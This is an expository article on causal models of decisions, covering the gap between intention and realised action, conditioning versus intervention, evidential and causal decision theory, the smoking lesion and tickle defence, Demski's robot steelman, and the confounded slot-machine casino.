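# Intention and realised action in causal models of decisions

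## How a causal graph represents a decision and the intention behind it

A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for direct causal influence. Statisticians use these graphs to estimate the effect of a treatment from data. Decision theorists and AI researchers use them to describe a choice: what the agent could observe when it chose, what its act causes, and what else affects the result. Most graphs of a choice have a single node for the act. Some have one node for what the agent decides to do and another for what it then does, so that researchers can study what happens when the two differ.

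Here, an intention is what the agent has decided to do before it acts, and the realised action is what it actually does. The two can differ, as when a patient decides to take a course of tablets but forgets, or a robot sends a command to its arm and the arm jams. A policy, or decision rule, is broader than an intention because it gives an act for each thing the agent might observe ("take the tablets if the doctor prescribes them, otherwise don't").

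"Intention" has another meaning in the same literature. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an intention is an outcome that an agent acts in order to cause, as when Alice waters her plants to make them grow.

### A graph with four nodes

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016), a paper on learning which treatments work, describes patients whose wealth nobody records. Rich patients always take a treatment because they can afford it, and they are healthier in general. Poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. A simplified version of this example, with invented numbers, is enough to introduce all the tools.

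Start with wealth, H. Half the patients are rich, and H stays hidden. Wealth influences the intention, I: a rich patient intends to take the treatment with probability 0.8, a poor one with probability 0.2. The intention influences the realised action, D. Patients do what they intend nine times in ten, and forgetfulness or an empty pharmacy accounts for the rest. The outcome, U, is recovery, and its probability depends on both the action and wealth:

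| | Takes the treatment | Goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Poor | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The causal graph has the arrows H → I → D → U and H → U. The treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 for everybody.

A graph without cycles, together with a probability distribution for each node given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), makes a Bayesian network. The probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor per node:

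P(h, i, d, u) = P(h) × P(i | h) × P(d | i) × P(u | h, d)

The network is a *causal* Bayesian network if it also gives the right probabilities when somebody sets a variable from outside. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines this as giving the variable its new value while every other node keeps its old distribution given its parents, so nothing upstream of the variable changes.

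*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 1994) uses a barometer to explain why observing and setting need separate notation. Observing a low reading tells someone something about an incoming storm, but forcing the needle to the same reading does not. Ordinary probability theory would treat the two cases alike because it has only one way of processing "the barometer reads x".

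Conditioning is the calculation for an observation. It updates beliefs about the causes of a variable as well as its effects. A rich patient ends up taking the treatment with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.26, so 74% of the patients who take it are rich. Write 1 for taking the treatment and for recovery. The formula P(U | D = d) then gives:

P(U = 1 | D = 1) = 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.4 = 0.696

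P(U = 1 | D = 0) = 0.26 × 0.7 + 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.404

The gap is 0.292, nearly three times what the treatment does for any patient.

Intervening is the calculation for a variable that somebody sets from outside, say in a trial that assigns the treatment by lot and makes sure of compliance. Pearl's notation for it is do(D = d). The operation removes the arrows into D (here the one from I) and leaves the rest of the graph intact, so the factor P(d | i) drops out of the product. Beliefs about the effects of D change, while wealth keeps its original odds. For P(U | do(D = d)) this gives:

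P(U = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

P(U = 1 | do(D = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

Now the gap is 0.1, the true effect. The other 0.192 came from wealth, an unobserved variable that influences both the action and the outcome (a hidden common cause).

Pearl also shows how to draw the intervention as part of the graph. D gets one more parent, F, which is "idle" when nobody interferes and "do(d)" when somebody forces D to take the value d. Conditioning on F = do(d) then gives the same probabilities as the do-operation. This is useful when the interference is itself an event to be modelled, such as a supervisor overruling a machine.

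The last tool is screening off. Among patients who intend to take the treatment, 80% of those who take it are rich, as are 80% of those who forget. The intention screens off the action from wealth, which means that once we know a patient's intention, learning the action doesn't change the probability that the patient is rich. In symbols, P(H | I, D) = P(H | I).

The general test for screening off is called d-separation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains it using three-node segments of a path. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), the ends are informative about each other until someone learns B. In a collider (A → B ← C), the ends become informative about each other once someone learns B or something downstream of it. Recovery is a collider between wealth and the action. So if a patient who intended to take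 the treatment has recovered, learning whether they took it slightly changes the probability that they are rich. That probability is 0.89 if they took the treatment and 0.90 if they didn't, because recovering unaided is a slightly better sign of good health.

Screening off also explains when observing a decision and setting it give the same result. Pearl proves that for someone who already knows the values of all of a variable's parents, it makes no difference whether the variable's value arose naturally or by intervention. In the example, the only parent of D is I, so it is enough to compare patients who have the same intention. Among patients who intend to take the treatment, those who take it recover with probability 0.72, compared with 0.62 for those who don't. Among patients who intend not to take it, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.38. The difference in each group is 0.1, which is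 the treatment's true effect, so no experiment is needed to find it.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that predict the results of their own movements, relies on the same fact. If the only arrow into the robot's action comes from the robot's recorded history, then conditioning on the action, given that history, equals intervening on it. The paper adds that every action in question must sometimes occur. If the patients had always done what they intended, the records would contain nobody who intended to take the treatment but went without it, and the comparison within each group would be impossible.

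### Influence diagrams leave the decision open

The patient graph gives every node a probability, including the action. An onlooker can use the action's probability to forecast what the patient will do, but it is less useful to the patient, who is still deciding and wants to know which act to choose.

A causal influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision from the chooser's side. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise, and structure nodes, which other papers call chance nodes, for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing.

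An example from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so the only information link into the decision comes from the step count on a fitness tracker.

Structure and utility nodes come with probabilities or functions of their parents, but the decision node has neither until the agent selects a policy. A policy is a function from the values of the observed variables (plus a private source of randomness, if the agent wants to randomise between acts) to an act. Adding the policy to the decision node turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model in which every variable has a probability distribution. The best policy is whichever gives the highest expected utility.

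Under this convention, a cause that influences the choice without the decision-maker observing it cannot be a parent of the decision, because every arrow into a decision is an information link. An arrow from wealth to the treatment decision, for example, would mean that patients observe their wealth and can respond to it as they see fit. Hammond and colleagues remark that influence diagrams in effect treat decisions as interventions, and the value set by an intervention does not depend on hidden causes.

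### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists have long disputed whether an agent *should* treat its own act as evidence, as if observing it from outside, or as an intervention. A decision node with no probability distribution cannot express this dispute, because conditioning on D = d requires D to have a probability. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) therefore use the node shapes of influence diagrams but assign probabilities to decisions, and they warn that the result is no longer an influence diagram. Each side of the dispute can then be written as one formula, where Obs is whatever the agent has observed before choosing.

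Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news, the d with the highest

E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best effects, the d with the highest

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

EDT and CDT can favour different choices for the patient once the treatment has a price. Suppose recovery is worth 1, the treatment costs 0.2, and the patient has no evidence about wealth or inclination apart from the act itself. Under EDT, the treatment scores 0.696 − 0.2 = 0.496 and going without scores 0.404, so the patient should take it. Under CDT, the treatment scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and going without scores 0.5, so the patient should decline it. CDT seems plainly right here, because the treatment costs 0.2 and brings an improvement of only 0.1 for rich and poor alike, but CDT is less convincing in other cases.

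The theories also need different data. MacDermott and colleagues point out that records of similar agents facing the same choice are enough for EDT. In principle, CDT needs a randomised trial run by someone who can assign acts from outside the system.

### Two ways to draw the chooser

One way to restore hidden influences to the graph is to add an intention node, such as I in the patient graph. This node represents what the agent has decided to do. It lies between the agent's state and the action node, and is a cause of the action. Hidden causes can influence the intention without being information the agent has, and the action can still differ from the intention.

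The idea appears in several literatures. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe agents that take their initial intention into account before committing to an action. Spohn's reflexive decision graphs, which are needed to model the toxin puzzle, are a related approach.

The other way is to draw the policy. Hammond and colleagues start from an ordinary graph and give every variable one additional parent, its mechanism, whose value is the rule or probability distribution that sets the variable. The result is a mechanised causal graph. For a recovery node the mechanism is the table of recovery probabilities. For a decision D it is the decision rule, which MacDermott and colleagues write as D̃. The policy thereby becomes a node like any other, something to condition on or intervene on. (Their own use for it, sorting decision theories by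 the node on which they operate, comes up again with Newcomb's problem.)

Mechanisms can have arrows between them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows why with the example of a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It lands where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips on ice to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese probabilities were swapped and the mouse learned of it, a sensible mouse would change its decision rule from choosing right to choosing left. So an arrow runs from the mechanism that determines the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule.

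Knowing what someone did can support different conclusions from knowing the rule they followed. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between how well off a worker is given that they *went* to university and given that they *always decide to go*. In their example, workers are either hard-working or lazy, and studying lowers a hard worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, and that "always go" and "go only if hard-working" are equally common rules among both types. A worker who went is then hard-working with probability 2/3, and the expected loss of utility from studying is 1.33. For a worker who always goes, the probability stays at 1/2 and the expected loss is 1.5. Attendance is evidence of diligence because lazy workers go under only one of the rules, but following the "always go" rule is not, because it is equally common among hard-working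 and lazy workers.

An intervention can likewise change either the act or the rule that produces it. Kenton and colleagues note that forcing an act changes the value of D but leaves its mechanism alone. If somebody shoves a mouse to the left, for example, it still has the rule "go right". Replacing the rule instead changes the act in every situation where the old and new rules differ. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) treats these as separate basic operations. It also tracks which interventions each agent can see before it selects a policy, since an agent can adapt only to a change it knows about.

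The intention node and the policy node carry the same information if the agent observes nothing before it acts and its policy involves no chance, because the policy then specifies a single act. If the agent does observe something first, the intention is what the policy yields for that observation. The intention therefore lies downstream of the policy, and many different policies can produce the same intention.

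### Partial views

Other people seldom have direct access to an intention or a policy. More often they have a partial view, such as a guess, a scan or a track record. A partial view is a variable that depends on the intention or policy but reveals only some of it. In the graph, it is a child of the intention node or the policy node.

A noisy reading is the simpler kind. Suppose a nurse talks to the patient beforehand and guesses the intention correctly four times in five. The guess is a new variable V, with an arrow I → V. If the nurse guesses "will take it", the patient is rich with probability 0.68, compared with 0.8 when that intention is known for certain. Once the intention is known, the guess adds no evidence about wealth, since I screens off V from H. The guess is still informative if only the action is known. Someone who took the treatment had intended to with probability 0.9, but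 this drops to 0.69 if the nurse had guessed "won't take it".

A view of a policy may also be limited because it covers the response to only one observation, even if it is accurate. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four deterministic policies, and knowing the exact response to one observation still leaves two of them possible. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* gives an example in which only one of the responses distinguishes the patients. Rich patients take the treatment regardless, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it, so only their behaviour without a prescription reveals which patients are rich. The paper proposes using compliance records as a partial view of the population's hidden make-up.

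Reading a single response from the policy also avoids a logical difficulty. Suppose a forecaster tells a patient what the patient will do. If the forecast depends on the act and the act depends on the forecast, the arrows form a loop, and a contrary patient can make every forecast false. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that an accurate prediction depend on the decision rule (the policy) instead of the decision. The question "What would this patient do on hearing forecast X?" is about one entry in the policy. The policy node is upstream of both the forecast and the act, so the loop disappears.

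### Where intention and action come apart

There are three places in such a graph where it matters that the intention and the action are separate nodes.

A hidden cause, H, may lie upstream of the intention, I. The arrow H → I makes the intention evidence about H. An act that the agent picks by tossing a coin, or in defiance of its first inclination, does not provide this evidence, so an agent that looks only at acts can mistake what usually accompanies an act for the act's effect. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) doubts that software often has this problem. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, and hence the causes of its outputs, so a learner with access to the program probably knows why it favours one action. That seems right for a learner that generates its own actions from inputs it can inspect, but less so for a system that learns from records of people's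 actions, because the records omit their reasons.

Someone else may also guess the intention and act on that guess. Suppose the nurse's guess V determines which patients get a bed, and a bed helps recovery. The graph then has a path I → V → U that bypasses the action. Forcing the action does not change V, because V is not downstream of D, but changing the intention alters the outcome even if the patient does the same thing.

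Finally, interference acts on the arrow from intention to action. Examples are the ice under the mouse, a faulty motor and a supervisor with an override switch. In each case something besides the intention has an arrow into D, which makes the action a collider. In the patient example, an agent that infers "I took it, so I must have meant to" is wrong one time in ten. If the agent also learns that something reversed its choice this time, it should conclude with certainty that it meant not to.

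Researchers who study bandits, learners that repeatedly pick from a set of options and see a reward each time, have had to decide which node to credit with the reward. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) separates the action the agent proposes from the action the environment implements, and reviews earlier schemes that credit one or the other. It reports that crediting the proposed action keeps the usual performance guarantees, while crediting the implemented action can do better but can also fail entirely. The patient example suggests that such a failure could arise when a hidden cause of the outcome also influences who complies, because the implemented action is then confounded and its average reward no longer measures its effect.

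## The smoking lesion: what knowing one's own inclination changes

The smoking lesion is a thought experiment with the same structure as the example of the rich and poor patients. The hidden cause is a lesion, a patch of abnormal tissue, that gives people an urge to smoke and also causes cancer. In the story (though not in real life) smoking itself is harmless, and no test for the lesion exists. Ruth enjoys smoking, and would rather smoke than abstain whether or not she is going to get cancer. Should she smoke?

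The usual answer is yes, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. CDT directly implies this answer. Philosophers disagree about whether EDT does too, and much of the disagreement depends on what Ruth knows about her own urges before she decides.

### With and without the urge

L stands for the lesion, T for the urge, D for smoking and C for cancer. The graph has the arrows L → T → D and L → C, and no arrow from D to C. The urge is only an inclination. Ruth can feel it and still decide against smoking, so it lies upstream of her intention. For now, we assume that she always does what she decides to do.

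Some invented numbers show what is at stake. One person in five has the lesion. The urge follows with probability 0.9 in people who have it and 0.1 in people who don't. People with the urge smoke with probability 0.9, and people without it with probability 0.1. Overall, then, 82% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 18% of the rest, and conditioning on the act alone gives:

P(L = 1 | D = 1) = 0.164 / 0.308 = 0.53

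P(L = 1 | D = 0) = 0.036 / 0.692 = 0.05

For somebody who has the urge and knows it, the figures are:

P(L = 1 | T = 1, D = 1) = 0.162 / 0.234 = 0.69

P(L = 1 | T = 1, D = 0) = 0.018 / 0.026 = 0.69

The urge is bad news, but the act adds nothing to it, because the urge screens off smoking from the lesion.

Now suppose that cancer strikes half the people with the lesion and a tenth of the others, that it costs 100, and that smoking is worth 10. The two theories then score Ruth's options as follows:

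| What Ruth knows before choosing | EDT: smoke | EDT: abstain | CDT: smoke | CDT: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the general figures | −21.3 | −12.1 | −8 | −18 |
| That she has the urge | −27.7 | −37.7 | −27.7 | −37.7 |

If Ruth follows EDT and ignores her urge, she abstains, giving up 10 without changing her chance of cancer. Once she takes the urge into account, both theories favour smoking by 10.

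### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT argue that a clear-headed agent is always in the position of the table's bottom row. They call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire that a would-be smoker can notice. In its best-known statement, *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), the philosopher Ellery Eells claims that EDT, properly applied, gives the same prescriptions as CDT in the supposed counterexamples. Dominance, the principle of taking an option that is better whatever the facts turn out to be, also gives these prescriptions.

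The argument has two premises, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in a 2014 book, calls mental causation and transparency. Mental causation means that the lesion affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Transparency means that the agent knows those beliefs and desires well enough to learn nothing more about them from the act. Together they imply that, for the agent, the act is no evidence about the lesion.

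Pearl's result about variables whose parents are all known then applies to Ruth's choice, so EDT and CDT cannot disagree.

Eells's original version also assumed that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that it screens them off from each other. Ruth's graph satisfies this, since smoking is uncorrelated with cancer among people known to have the lesion. Eells and Sober later defended EDT without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. They conclude that EDT's presuppositions concern the nature of rational deliberation, not causality. The defence therefore depends on whether real agents deliberate with the self-knowledge it requires.

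### Reading one's own urges badly

People misjudge their own desires. Ruth's introspection is then a partial view of the urge, a reading R with an arrow T → R, and she knows the reading but not the urge itself. Suppose the reading is "urge". The effect on EDT depends on how accurate such readings are:

| How often introspection is right | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she abstains | Expected loss that smoking signals | EDT's choice |
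|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.53 | 0.05 | 19.2 | Abstain |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 18.8 | Abstain |
| 99% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 5.4 | Smoke |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Smoke |

Introspection that is right 90% of the time barely helps. Detecting an urge by introspection is nine-to-one evidence that the urge is there, but abstaining would be equally strong evidence against it, so the two cancel and the probability of a lesion returns to its initial 0.2. With these stakes, introspection has to be right nearly 98% of the time before EDT recommends smoking. The tickle defence therefore requires much more than a rough idea of one's own motives, at least when the act itself is strong evidence of them.

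However, an inaccurate reading does harm only if the urge also influences the act by some other route, so that the agent's choices respond to an urge its beliefs do not register. If Ruth decides purely on the basis of her introspective reading, the graph becomes L → T → R → D, and the reading is the only parent of the act. The reading then screens off the act from the lesion, even if it is wrong half the time. The agent must therefore know whatever drives its choice, whether or not that is an accurate picture of its desires.

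### A lesion that bypasses the urge

Mental causation can fail while transparency holds. Suppose Ruth knows that she has the urge, but the lesion also affects her in some other way, so that people with the urge smoke with probability 0.95 if they have the lesion and 0.7 if they don't. Given the urge, the probability of a lesion is now 0.75 if she smokes and 0.27 if she abstains. That gap is as wide as it was when she knew nothing about herself, so EDT again recommends abstaining.

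It matters where the extra influence enters. If the lesion acts on Ruth's hand after she has made up her mind, her intention is still no evidence about the lesion once she knows her urge. She should then evaluate her real options, "decide to smoke" and "decide to abstain", and the correlation between smoking and the lesion no longer bears on her choice. Talbott's *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems* (1987) compares genetically influenced choices to a story in which a predictor makes her own forecasts come true by interfering with the agent's decision, and argues that causal and evidential theories, suitably qualified, agree in such cases.

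The harder case for the defence is a lesion that acts on the deliberation, for instance by making its carriers receptive to arguments that end in smoking. The intention is then evidence about the lesion even when Ruth knows all her desires. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, sets out Eells's answer as a graph. A hidden cause can influence behaviour only through the intention, because the intention is a complete cause of the act. An agent aware of its intention has therefore screened off the act from everything further back. (Spohn also describes a variant, relevant to the toxin puzzle below, in which the desire to smoke itself causes the cancer.)

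Ruth wants advice about which intention to form, but she cannot use knowledge of the intention until she has formed it. An extended version of the argument, the metatickle defence, tries to solve this problem by treating deliberation as a process. At each stage Ruth has a tentative leaning, notices it, and updates her beliefs about the lesion before she deliberates further. By the time she settles on an intention, she has already taken into account any evidence from her leanings that she has the lesion.

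Whether deliberation runs that way depends on the model. Huttegger writes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that other philosophers have used dynamical models of deliberation to argue that the tickle defence is unsound. He replies that a proper understanding of rational deliberation leads to processes for which the defence works, though he calls his proposal modest. Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026) return to the topic in *Tickles, iteration, and habits*.

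### Could agents who follow EDT produce the correlation?

Abram Demski raises a different objection in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), which is that the story contradicts itself. In the puzzle, people with the lesion smoke more. But if those people follow EDT, and abstaining is the right choice under EDT, then they don't smoke more.

Suppose everybody in Ruth's town follows EDT, believes the published figures and cannot detect any urges. They all abstain from smoking. The only smoking left is accidental, and accidents are equally common with and without the lesion, so the correlation that persuaded everyone to abstain has disappeared. Now suppose that they can detect their urges. Those with the urge smoke, so smoking is correlated with the lesion across the town, but each resident has taken into account whether they have the urge before choosing. The residents have no grounds for abstaining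 in either case.

One could answer that the figures come from the general public, most of whom have never heard of decision theory. Ruth must then judge whether a pattern among ordinary smokers applies to somebody who chooses as she does. This is rarely a problem for an ordinary causal effect, because poison harms people whatever their reason for drinking it. But a correlation that depends on people's reasons for acting can vanish when those reasons change. A causal graph shows this difference in the direction of its arrows. A follower of EDT has to find it in records of people who decide as she does, and for an unusual decision-maker there may be none.

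### Robots that don't know what they like

A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument one might want to reject. In his steelman of the smoking lesion, Demski tries to rebuild the problem so that agents following EDT can actually face it, by taking away their self-knowledge.

Two kinds of robot exist in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others get nothing from it and value it at −1, the cost of buying something to smoke. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not, and spares the rest. The robots have no access to the list. Each kind would value the possible results as follows:

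| Robot and act | If destroyed | If spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Each robot has two parts. An epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs about the world, and a decision module combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to score the acts. The beliefs cover everything in the story except which utility function the robot itself has. The epistemic module also has no access to the decision module's workings, which rules out the tickle defence. The robot can therefore learn about its own utility function only from its acts.

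The robots also act at random once in a while, so that neither act ever has probability zero. Say this happens in such a way that a robot with no wish to smoke smokes 1% of the time. Under EDT, a smoke-lover's scores are:

smoking: 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smokes)

abstaining: −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstains)

If robots smoke only by accident, smoking is no evidence of being on the list. The probability of being on it is 0.5 whether or not a robot smokes, so smoking scores −40 and abstaining −50, and the smoke-lovers start to smoke. But if they smoke freely while the others don't, smoking becomes a near-certain sign of being on the list. Smoking then scores about −90 and abstaining about 0, so the smoke-lovers stop.

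The balance is reached when smoking raises the probability of being a smoke-lover from 0.5 to 0.6. This happens when smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others, or 1.5% of the time. Nearly all smoke-lovers therefore miss a pleasure worth 10 to avoid evidence about a fate they cannot change.

In the comments, a reader calculated that, in equilibrium, smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke if they make up less than 90% of the population. Above 90%, abstaining reassures them so little that they smoke part of the time, and at 95% they smoke in about 53% of cases.

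Under CDT the probability of being a smoke-lover stays at 0.5 whichever act the robot considers. A smoke-lover scores −40 by smoking and −50 by abstaining, so it smokes. The other robots would score 1 less by smoking, so they abstain, and every robot gets the best result available to it.

Demski concludes that this looks like a real mistake by EDT and a case where CDT is needed. He connects it to a possible reason for having CDT at all. Ideal agents could condition on every input to their decision, so the two theories would not differ for them. Imperfect agents cannot do this, so EDT misleads them, while CDT cuts exactly the connections that full self-knowledge would have screened off.

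Demski also considers whether "updateless" reasoning could rescue EDT. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy before it has observed anything. This helps in several other puzzles but not here, because the robots' problem comes from what they don't know, and reasoning from even less knowledge would not help them. One commenter proposed that the robots could rewrite themselves to follow CDT, with access to their true utility function. Demski answered that the robots who dislike smoking would expect to be worse off, because their epistemic modules could not rule out that the rewritten robot would smoke.

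Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed and that the lesson may simply be to build agents that know their own utility functions. But he thinks the design is a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems, and not a bad model of one way humans are ignorant of their own values.

### When ignoring the evidence is the mistake

Johannes Treutlein, another writer on decision theory, answered in the comments with a case in which the same kind of ignorance makes CDT fail. The case keeps the hunter and the two kinds of robot, but the robots no longer care about being destroyed as such. A smoke-lover gains 10 from the pleasure of smoking, then loses 100 by becoming terribly ill, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth +10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter comes and −90 if he doesn't. Smoking is always worth −100 to the other robots, and abstaining is worth 0 to all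 of them, smoke-lovers included.

The hunter comes for smoke-lovers whether or not they smoke, so they should smoke. A smoke-lover following CDT thinks it has a 0.5 chance of being a smoke-lover, so it gives smoking a score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It therefore gives smoking a score of about 10 and smokes.

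EDT's success here depends on an inference that works only if smoke-lovers already smoke much more often than the others do by accident. With these payoffs, smoking has to make the robot more than 90% sure that it is a smoke-lover, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If smoke-lovers expect each other to abstain, smoking is weak evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they all continue to abstain.

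A commenter defended CDT by retelling the case with a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic things and torments evil people for life, and nobody knows for certain which kind they are. In a kingdom where half the people are evil, leaving the sword alone seems sensible. Someone who felt a warm glow at the thought of heroism could take it as a sign of goodness and pick up the sword. But that glow is extra evidence, a "tickle", which Treutlein's robots lack. The retelling makes CDT's caution more attractive, but it doesn't fully answer Treutlein. Even without a glow, his robots know that only one kind of robot would ever want to smoke, and CDT doesn't use that knowledge.

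Demski agreed that a good rule should do two things at once. It should use what an act reveals about the agent, without treating the act as a way of changing it. He suggested scoring each act by its gain over the alternative, holding fixed what the act reveals. For an act a and its alternative b:

Gain(a) = E[U | a] − E[U | a, do(b)]

For a smoke-lover in the original robot story, smoking gains 10 and abstaining gains −10, so it correctly smokes. In Treutlein's version, smoking also gains 10, but abstaining leaves the robot unsure of its type, and the gain from abstaining is 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | abstains). With equal numbers of both kinds, this gain is at least 40, more than the 10 from smoking, so smoke-lovers following the rule abstain. Treutlein pointed this out and Demski accepted it. The proposal resembles Richard Jeffrey's requirement of ratifiability, which comes up in the cosmic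 ray problem.

Treutlein argues that the robots' formula is incoherent. A smoke-lover allows that it might not be one, yet values the outcome in that case by a smoke-lover's tastes. A consistent robot would value each case by the tastes it would have in that case. In the first story, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 to every robot. Both kinds would make the same calculation and reach the same decision, so the act would be no evidence of a robot's kind. EDT and CDT would then agree that all robots should smoke.

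The consistent formula removes the conflict but only part of the loss that comes from robots not knowing their own tastes. If every robot smokes, smoking adds 4.5 per robot on average. CDT with the original formula adds 5, because the robots that dislike smoking don't smoke, and EDT with the original formula adds almost nothing. A robot therefore benefits from access to its own tastes, even if that access is in a module that cannot report them.

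Another commenter looked for an example with a less artificial kind of ignorance. An agent can attempt a mission with even odds, gaining 100 if it succeeds and losing 1,000 if it fails. By giving up 10, it can first run a computation that moves the probability of success to either 1% or 99%. The expected value is 34.5 if the agent computes first and −450 if it attempts the mission without computing. The commenter feared that an agent following EDT would reason, "If I attempt it, I must have computed a 99% chance," and attempt the mission without computing.

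Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the computation yet. An agent that remembers this does not make the mistake. The commenter conceded that the example rested on a confusion, but kept it to indicate roughly how badly designed an agent has to be before the two theories lead to different choices.

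## The confounded slot machines: using one's own inclination as evidence

Ruth's urge to smoke is bad news about her health, but it isn't evidence about which act is better, since smoking gains her 10 with or without the lesion. In other problems, the hidden causes of an inclination also affect which act is better, so the inclination is useful evidence. The best-known example is an imaginary casino in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), designed to show how standard learning algorithms can fail.

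### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

The casino has two models of slot machine, M1 and M2. Which one a gambler goes for depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Sober gamblers go for M1 when the lights are steady and M2 when they blink. Drunk gamblers do the reverse. Half of all gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. The casino knows about this pattern but the gamblers don't.

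The machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino sets the probability of winning accordingly:

| Gambler | Lights | Goes for | M1 pays out | M2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Steady | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the gambler goes for the machine that pays less. Those who go for M1 are equally likely to come from the first row or the last, so they win with probability (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. Those who go for M2 also win with probability 0.15.

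The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor and pay them to play a machine chosen at random. Under this test, M1 and M2 each pay out with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires.

Gamblers would do best by going against their inclination. Someone inclined towards M1 would win on M2 with probability (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45:

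| | Plays M1 | Plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined towards M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Inclined towards M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Everybody, at random | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even a gambler who knew about the drunkenness and the lights could not beat 45%, the average of the better payouts in the four rows. A gambler cannot infer either factor individually from the inclination, but can infer which machine is better.

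If the machine played is the only variable in the formula, neither EDT nor CDT can distinguish between the machines. Conditioning on the machine played gives 0.15 for both machines, and intervening on it gives 0.30 for both.

### Condition on the intention, intervene on the action

Let I be the machine that the gambler is about to play, X the machine they actually play, and Y = 1 mean a win. The hidden factors have arrows into both I and Y. X normally copies I and has an arrow into Y.

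Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose a procedure that they call the regret decision criterion. The gambler lets an inclination form and notices it, but stops before acting on it. The gambler then treats the inclination as an observation and asks, for each machine, how often people with this inclination would win if they played it. The final choice is the machine x with the highest

E[Y | do(X = x), I = i]

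The inclination therefore counts as evidence about the hidden factors, but the final choice does not.

This is CDT's formula with the inclination as the observation, so a follower of CDT who takes their inclination into account will already choose correctly. By the tickle defence, EDT recommends the same choice, provided there are records of people who acted against their inclinations for reasons unrelated to the hidden factors.

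The rule sometimes favours following an inclination rather than defying it, as when a doctor's hunches pick up real signs of a patient's condition. In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it. The two do equally well if no hidden cause influences both the choice and the reward.

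### Measuring what would have happened

In a graph with a single node for the act, the same quantity is harder to interpret. It becomes the probability that people *who play M1* would have won *had they played M2*. This is a counterfactual, because it combines what somebody does in one world with the result of doing something else in another. Pearl's causal hierarchy separates counterfactuals from two simpler kinds of question, about what we see and about what happens when we intervene. Watching the casino floor shows how people inclined towards M1 do on M1, but not on M2. The inspectors' trial shows how people do on both machines, but doesn't record their inclinations.

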